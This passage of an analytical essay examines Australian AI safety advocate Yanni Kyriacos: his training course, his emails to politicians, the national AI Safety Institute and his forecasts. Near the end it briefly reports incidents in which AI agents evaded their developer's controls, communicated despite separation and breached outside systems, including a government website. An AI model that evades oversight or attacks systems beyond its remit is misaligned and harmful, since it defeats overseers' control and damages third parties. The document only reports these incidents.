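One reader asked what influence a small country could have. The reader suggested that New Zealand's government has to accept the rules larger countries make, because it has no national generative AI companies and few resources to commit. Another reader answered that small countries can also voice their views through the United Nations.

Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* argues more broadly against trying to influence AI development from countries outside the United States and China. According to the forum post *Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers*, safety advocates who put a global cause ahead of their own country's interests lose credibility at home. The post recommends that they spend their limited talent and money on national AI strategy instead. If that is right, Kyriacos's wish to keep people at home still makes sense, but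 those who stay should do different work.

His argument became stronger when Australia announced its institute in November 2025, because this gave people a specific local employer to aim for. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reported that experts polled by Good Ancestors were excited about working there but warned that too much red tape could deter the best candidates. A part-time course may also lose fewer people than a residential one, since it attracts those whose jobs or families tie them to a city. But TARA describes itself as a route into programmes such as MATS and LASR Labs, which are based in Berkeley and London, and its published results don't show how many graduates stayed in Australia.

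### Freelancing and the 2026 rounds

The pilot ended in the same month as Kyriacos's grant, and TARA had no money for a second course. He freelanced until November 2025. The only account of this period is his LinkedIn profile, where he lists three projects. He wrote the business case for a new AI safety organisation, with a grant from what he calls the AI Safety Tactical Fund. He helped an entrepreneur design a website where the public could donate to AI safety work, and he created the content for an open online course. He names no clients and doesn't say whether any of the projects launched.

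The same profile dates his role as TARA's founder and director from December 2025. The course now had its own team and was no longer an AIS ANZ project. Broeren managed the technical programme, while Gardner-Challis, Wilhelm and Kidd became advisers. The new syllabus included reinforcement learning, which the pilot had left out. TARA planned to hire three or four teaching assistants, each looking after about 26 people in two cities, compared with 21 people for the pilot's only assistant.

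TARA aimed to run the first 2026 round in seven cities. About a week before the start, Kyriacos announced in *yanni kyriacos's quick takes* that it had accepted about 75 people in six: Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Manila, Tokyo and Singapore. Taipei was no longer included. He also reopened applications until 1 March to fill nine more places. The round was more than three times the size of the pilot, but the late places suggest that in some cities, demand was not far ahead of supply. The pilot report had expressed hope for a larger pool of applicants so that TARA could be more selective.

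The round was due to finish on 13 June. TARA has not published a separate report on it, so the number who finished is unknown. The July recruitment notice lists satisfaction with the programme's management at 95%, compared with 100% in the pilot, and the recommendation score at 90%, down from 94.3%. It also reports that 91% of participants were more likely to pursue a career in AI safety. These figures probably include the new participants, though the notice doesn't specify this. If they do, the course kept most of its popularity as it grew.

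For the second round of 2026, TARA listed twelve possible cities. It kept the original seven, including Taipei, and added Hong Kong, Bangalore, Delhi, Hyderabad and Auckland. Applications closed on 26 July, and TARA planned to choose the final cities based on the number and quality of applicants. In August it was still advertising for a teacher, at A$80 an hour for about 13 hours a week. Over 14 weeks that comes to A$14,560, or A$560 per participant if each teacher still has 26 participants. That would be well over half of the pilot's total reported spending per participant.

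There is no public record of which cities went ahead in the second round, how many people enrolled or how they did. It is also unclear who funded either 2026 round. According to the pilot report, TARA could eventually train more than 1,000 people a year. Even if all twelve cities ran with the first round's average number of participants per city, the total for 2026 would be about 225.

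## Approaching politicians and the case for public campaigning

Kyriacos also tried to influence governments, mostly as a private citizen. His earliest dated attempt is a submission that a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry into AI received on 5 October 2023. Kyriacos (2023), in *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales*, urged the state to work with other governments on a national AI safety laboratory that would test AI products before they went on sale and monitor them afterwards. He compared the testing to car safety tests, and wanted a way to block AI products until they had passed. He pointed to models including Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce.

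His other proposal was that New South Wales sign AI contracts only with developers that could show a strong commitment to safety, including investment and computing power devoted to it. The state already had a framework under which officials were asked to consider the secondary, or indirect, harms of using an AI system. Kyriacos wanted them to include the money and prestige that a contract gives the developer, since hiring a careless company helps it grow. The proposal needed no new institution, but he didn't say how much commitment would be enough, and a strict standard might have left the state with few suppliers.

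He also made a submission to the federal Senate's inquiry on adopting AI, which began in March 2024. The Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 1* lists it as number 197, close to submissions from Jack Payne (193), later of Lyptus Research, and Nelson Gardner-Challis (194), who helped to build TARA. All three may have been answering the same call for submissions, since AIS ANZ and Good Ancestors promoted such consultations.

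### Twenty-one emails

By early 2024 Kyriacos was emailing politicians to ask for meetings. He later posted the text, about 800 words long. He began by telling the recipient that he lived near their electorate and would like to discuss the risks of AI. He mentioned his community organising and his support for Australians for AI Safety, a group that wanted a government AI commission.

He then moved from familiar risks, disinformation and mass unemployment, to extreme ones. He wrote that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would end humanity. He argued that companies wouldn't stop voluntarily because they feared losing ground to competitors, so governments would have to impose a pause. Countries have the same fear about each other, so the pause would have to be international.

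He asked for something much smaller, a national or regional AI safety body, which he compared to the bodies that deal with plane crashes and tsunamis. In another post, Kyriacos drew on a marketing text by Field and Binet, who recommend working on immediate and long-term sales separately. He thought AI safety campaigners should likewise keep offering governments things they could "buy now". A safety body fits that description far better than a worldwide pause.

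The letter contained at least one clear error. Kyriacos wrote that forecasters in 2020 had expected AI to pass university entrance exams by 2050, and that GPT-4 had done so in 2023. A reader checked the forecasting question he had linked and found that it required much more, including passing a Turing test and learning a difficult Atari game from limited play. Kyriacos also wrote that Australia had committed to a safety body at the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. Ministers later dated that commitment to the Seoul summit of May 2024, which took place after he posted the letter.

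He reported that his first seven emails led to two meetings, and that the total was four after 19 emails and still four after 21. He says the meetings were friendly and each politician agreed to do something small. According to him, the Assistant Minister for Defence promised, at his request, to email the minister responsible for AI in support of an AI safety institute. The assistant minister also seemed to agree that weapons shouldn't be fully autonomous. Kyriacos is the only source for these promises, and he hasn't reported whether anyone kept them.

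Kyriacos got four meetings from 21 emails, a rate of 19%. This shows that someone without an official position could get a hearing for little money and while holding a job, but it is weak evidence of how often other people would succeed. With so few emails, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 40%. Kyriacos was also a practised marketer, he may have chosen politicians likely to reply, and he was writing soon after the Bletchley summit had put AI in the news. He didn't test a shorter letter or a different sender. Most importantly, the meeting rate doesn't measure whether any politician went on to act differently.

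ControlAI, a campaign group that also cold-emails politicians, has since tried this on a much larger scale in Britain. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) reports that the group briefed more than 150 lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 had supported its campaign on superintelligence and binding regulation. These are the group's own figures, but public support is a better measure of success than a friendly meeting. Kyriacos's basic idea therefore looks sound, though ControlAI is an organisation and he was one volunteer.

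### The Australian AI Safety Institute

Australia got its institute about a year and a half after the emails. On 25 November 2025, industry minister Tim Ayres and assistant minister for technology Andrew Charlton announced that it would assess new AI capabilities, publish research and advise on changes to the law (Ayres and Charlton, 2025, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*).

No public evidence connects the decision to Kyriacos's meetings. At the press conference recorded in *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute* (Ayres, 2025), both ministers said that Australia was keeping the commitment it had made at Seoul. In an internal brief from the week of the announcement, *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), officials similarly told the minister that the institute would reaffirm Australia's commitments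 under the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris agreements. The public version of the brief doesn't mention Kyriacos, but officials blacked out parts of it.

The assistant minister's email, if he sent it, could have arrived before the Seoul summit. But many other governments made the same commitment there, so one email in Canberra is unlikely to have been the cause. Several Australian groups were also asking for an institute. Australians for AI Safety made it the focus of Senate testimony in 2024, and Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, published a discussion paper called *The case for an Australian AI Safety Institute*. An institute was also one of PauseAI Australia's three main policy goals. Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025) describes the decision as a response to calls dating back to 2023. The evidence supports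 crediting Kyriacos only as one of the people who made those calls.

When the government was setting up an AI advisory body, he had also forecast a 30% chance of an institute within nine months, 50% within 12 and 80% within 18. He posted this no later than January 2025, so the announcement came more than nine months later. It came within 18 months if he made the forecast after late May 2024.

By July 2026 the institute, led by Kate Conroy, was testing frontier models, the most capable ones available. Charlton stressed in *AI Safety Forum* that the institute works with regulators but isn't one. It therefore does the testing that Kyriacos proposed in 2023 but can't keep a product off the market.

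Australia may soon add that power. The Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026) reports that the government decided to create a regulator after a rogue OpenAI system breached a health department website. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the planned rules include independent checks of frontier models. If companies have to pass those checks before operating in Australia, the result will be close to his comparison with cars.

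### The case for a global moratorium

Besides an institute, Kyriacos wants a global moratorium on building superintelligent AI. He wrote on his forum profile that "Creating superintelligent artificial agents without a worldwide referendum is ethically unjustifiable" and that a moratorium is needed until there is a consensus on whether to build them. The statement was on his profile by April 2024 and still there in 2025. He later argued that a pause should also cover the use of AI, since spreading existing systems a thousand times more widely could transform society without any new model.

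This is an argument about consent, so it would apply even if superintelligence were safe. Nobody has the authority to hold a worldwide referendum, and a consensus is harder to reach than a majority, so in practice the moratorium would be indefinite. In his August 2023 forum question about a pause, he had instead objected to the danger, and referred to a threshold of about a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe. A developer could in principle meet that threshold without anyone's permission.

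A pause would also delay the benefits of AI, as Linch, a forum user who works for the LTFF, pointed out in a related argument. Some people expect advanced AI to cure cancer, and anyone who gives no special weight to future generations might accept a fair amount of risk to get the cure a year sooner. Kyriacos replied that he would find working on such technology acceptable for someone who put the risk below about 0.01%, but found it hard to believe that anyone did. That threshold is ten times stricter than the figure in his 2023 question.

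Most replies to that question were about strategy. One reader suspected that most effective altruists who worry about extinction would press a magic button to pause AI everywhere, but said this was very different from thinking that campaigning for a pause was the best use of their time. Kyriacos replied that the reader would be surprised how many wouldn't press it, and asked which published work on the impact of advocacy the reader was relying on. The reader suggested that he run a poll.

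Another reader argued that a partly successful campaign could make things worse. A pause might cover only some countries, end too early or slow down only the most careful companies. Less careful rivals would then catch up, leaving more companies competing at the frontier. Companies could also keep acquiring chips during the pause and train much larger models as soon as it ended, producing a sudden jump in ability.

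Because Kyriacos expected very powerful AI within about ten years, he thought the leading companies were too far ahead for rivals to matter much. He said even a limited success would reveal a strategy that others could expand, and complained that the reader seemed to want a perfect plan or nothing. The reader thought the companies' lead was small, but welcomed early wins that moved towards worldwide monitoring of computing power and tests for dangerous abilities.

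Their disagreement is therefore partly about which early wins to seek. Both could support a safety institute that tests models as an early win. Kyriacos's letter argues at length for a pause but makes a modest request, so it suits this approach better than his profile does.

### Public support and who uses it

Kyriacos thinks AI safety has less money, talent, time and political influence than its opponents. "We have only one distinct advantage: support from the general public," he wrote, and he wanted campaigners to start using it immediately. Polls provide some evidence of that support. In the discussion of his 2023 question, a reader cited a survey in which 51% of respondents backed a pause and 25% opposed it. Australians for AI Safety cited a Lowy Institute poll in which more than half of Australians thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits.

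But people can agree with a pollster about AI without caring enough to vote or protest over it. When another reader cited polling on technology companies, Kyriacos himself replied that some surveys measure "prompted attitudes rather than salient ones", meaning opinions people give when asked rather than ones already on their minds. The small audience for PauseAI Australia's newsletter gives a sense of the difference, as the group celebrated reaching 70 subscribers in January 2026.

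The AI safety movement may need allies with more immediate worries. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticises the movement for raising the alarm before building a coalition with broad appeal. Kyriacos had already seen the need for such allies. He and Greg Sadler, the head of Good Ancestors, met the president of the Australian Association of Voice Actors and found that they shared concerns about deepfakes, unemployment, companies' legal liability and the speed of AI development. He proposed that somebody hire a partnerships manager to find more such allies, and a volunteer coordinator to help members of the public write to politicians.

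Kyriacos also wanted a new organisation, modelled on the anti-poverty group RESULTS Australia, to turn public concern about AI into meetings with politicians. He believed PauseAI concentrated on protests and the media, and he leaned towards keeping lobbying separate, though he was "pretty unsure".

PauseAI's founder, who posts as joepio, replied that protests were only a small part of the group's work. He thought most of its results came from volunteers lobbying out of public view. He had built a tool to help them write to their representatives and run workshops on using it. He spent more time contacting politicians and journalists than protesting. He thought the two methods worked well together, as they do for Greenpeace, because protests attract volunteers and show politicians that a lobbyist represents a larger group.

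This answers the complaint that nobody was doing the work, but Kyriacos also had a narrower one. Ten months after meeting the assistant minister, he wrote that he still knew of no organisation with significant funding whose main activity was this work. ControlAI's British campaign, which was just beginning around then, has made that complaint out of date.

Kyriacos wrote that he would gladly spend 30 minutes a day contacting politicians, but his LTFF grant didn't cover it. Linch, speaking personally, replied that it was usually bad if a grant led people to do work they considered less useful. Linch thought the fund probably couldn't pay for lobbying or anything close to it, but wanted to look for an arrangement that would work. Kyriacos suggested continuing by email, and neither reported the outcome. Kyriacos had planned another update after 50 emails but seems to have stopped at 21.

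Kyriacos explained the lack of campaigning differently. He wrote that "Hammers love Nails," meaning that effective altruists are good at research and therefore think the world needs more of it. He suspected that many found protests embarrassing, and urged anyone considering a career in AI safety to ask what really motivated them. One reader agreed that many effective altruists were still "allergic" to direct political advocacy.

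Another answered that the bias works in both directions, because people who like action probably undervalue research. This applies to Kyriacos as much as anyone, since he came from marketing and recommends campaigning. He did try to avoid getting stuck in his position. When he called for five times as much advocacy for a pause, he said that in a year he might decide there had been enough. Temperament may explain why effective altruists don't volunteer to lobby, but Linch's reply suggests that restrictions on funders help to explain why few people were doing it full-time.

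### Two forecasts

Kyriacos expected public concern about AI to stay fairly flat for a couple of years and then surge, perhaps around 2026, when capable AI agents arrived. He thought the surge might be larger than the one after ChatGPT's release. A reader replied that concern followed real-world effects, which had been small since 2022.

Kyriacos's forecast was right about the approximate date of the surge and about agents as its cause. In November 2026 The Straits Times described growing "global unease" after a series of hacking incidents involving companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Australian government responded with plans for binding rules. A newspaper's description can't show whether the surge was larger than the one in 2022 and 2023, because it doesn't measure public opinion.

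His forecast about jobs was much worse. He saw "a good chance" of 15% unemployment in less than two years, caused mainly by AI agents, but didn't name a country. When he made a similar prediction for the next three years, one reader objected that American unemployment had risen by only 0.7 percentage points in the nearly two years since ChatGPT's release. Another noted that it had risen from 5% to 10% in about two years during the financial crisis.

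Kyriacos made the two-year forecast no later than January 2025, so it runs out by January 2027. It has almost certainly failed, because official US unemployment was still below 5% at the end of 2025 and would have had to more than triple in about a year. This matters to his case for campaigning because he expected job losses to bring a wave of new supporters and wanted public messages ready for them. In Australia, a security breach rather than job losses prompted the new rules.

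### Explaining an incident to relatives

In September 2026 Kyriacos shared a script on the EA Forum for explaining a July incident to relatives who don't follow AI. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had evaded its controls and attacked another company's systems. He had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write the script for him to read aloud on Father's Day, and he invited others to adapt it by adding an example from their own conversations.

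Unlike his letter to politicians, the script has no extinction percentages and hardly any technical terms. It compares the test to an exam, with the agents as students in separate rooms who couldn't talk to each other until they found a way. It then describes how quickly the technology is advancing, and includes the reassurance that the agents were caught and "nothing terrible happened". It mentions that more than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the industry to slow down, but includes no request for the relatives to sign anything or write to a politician.
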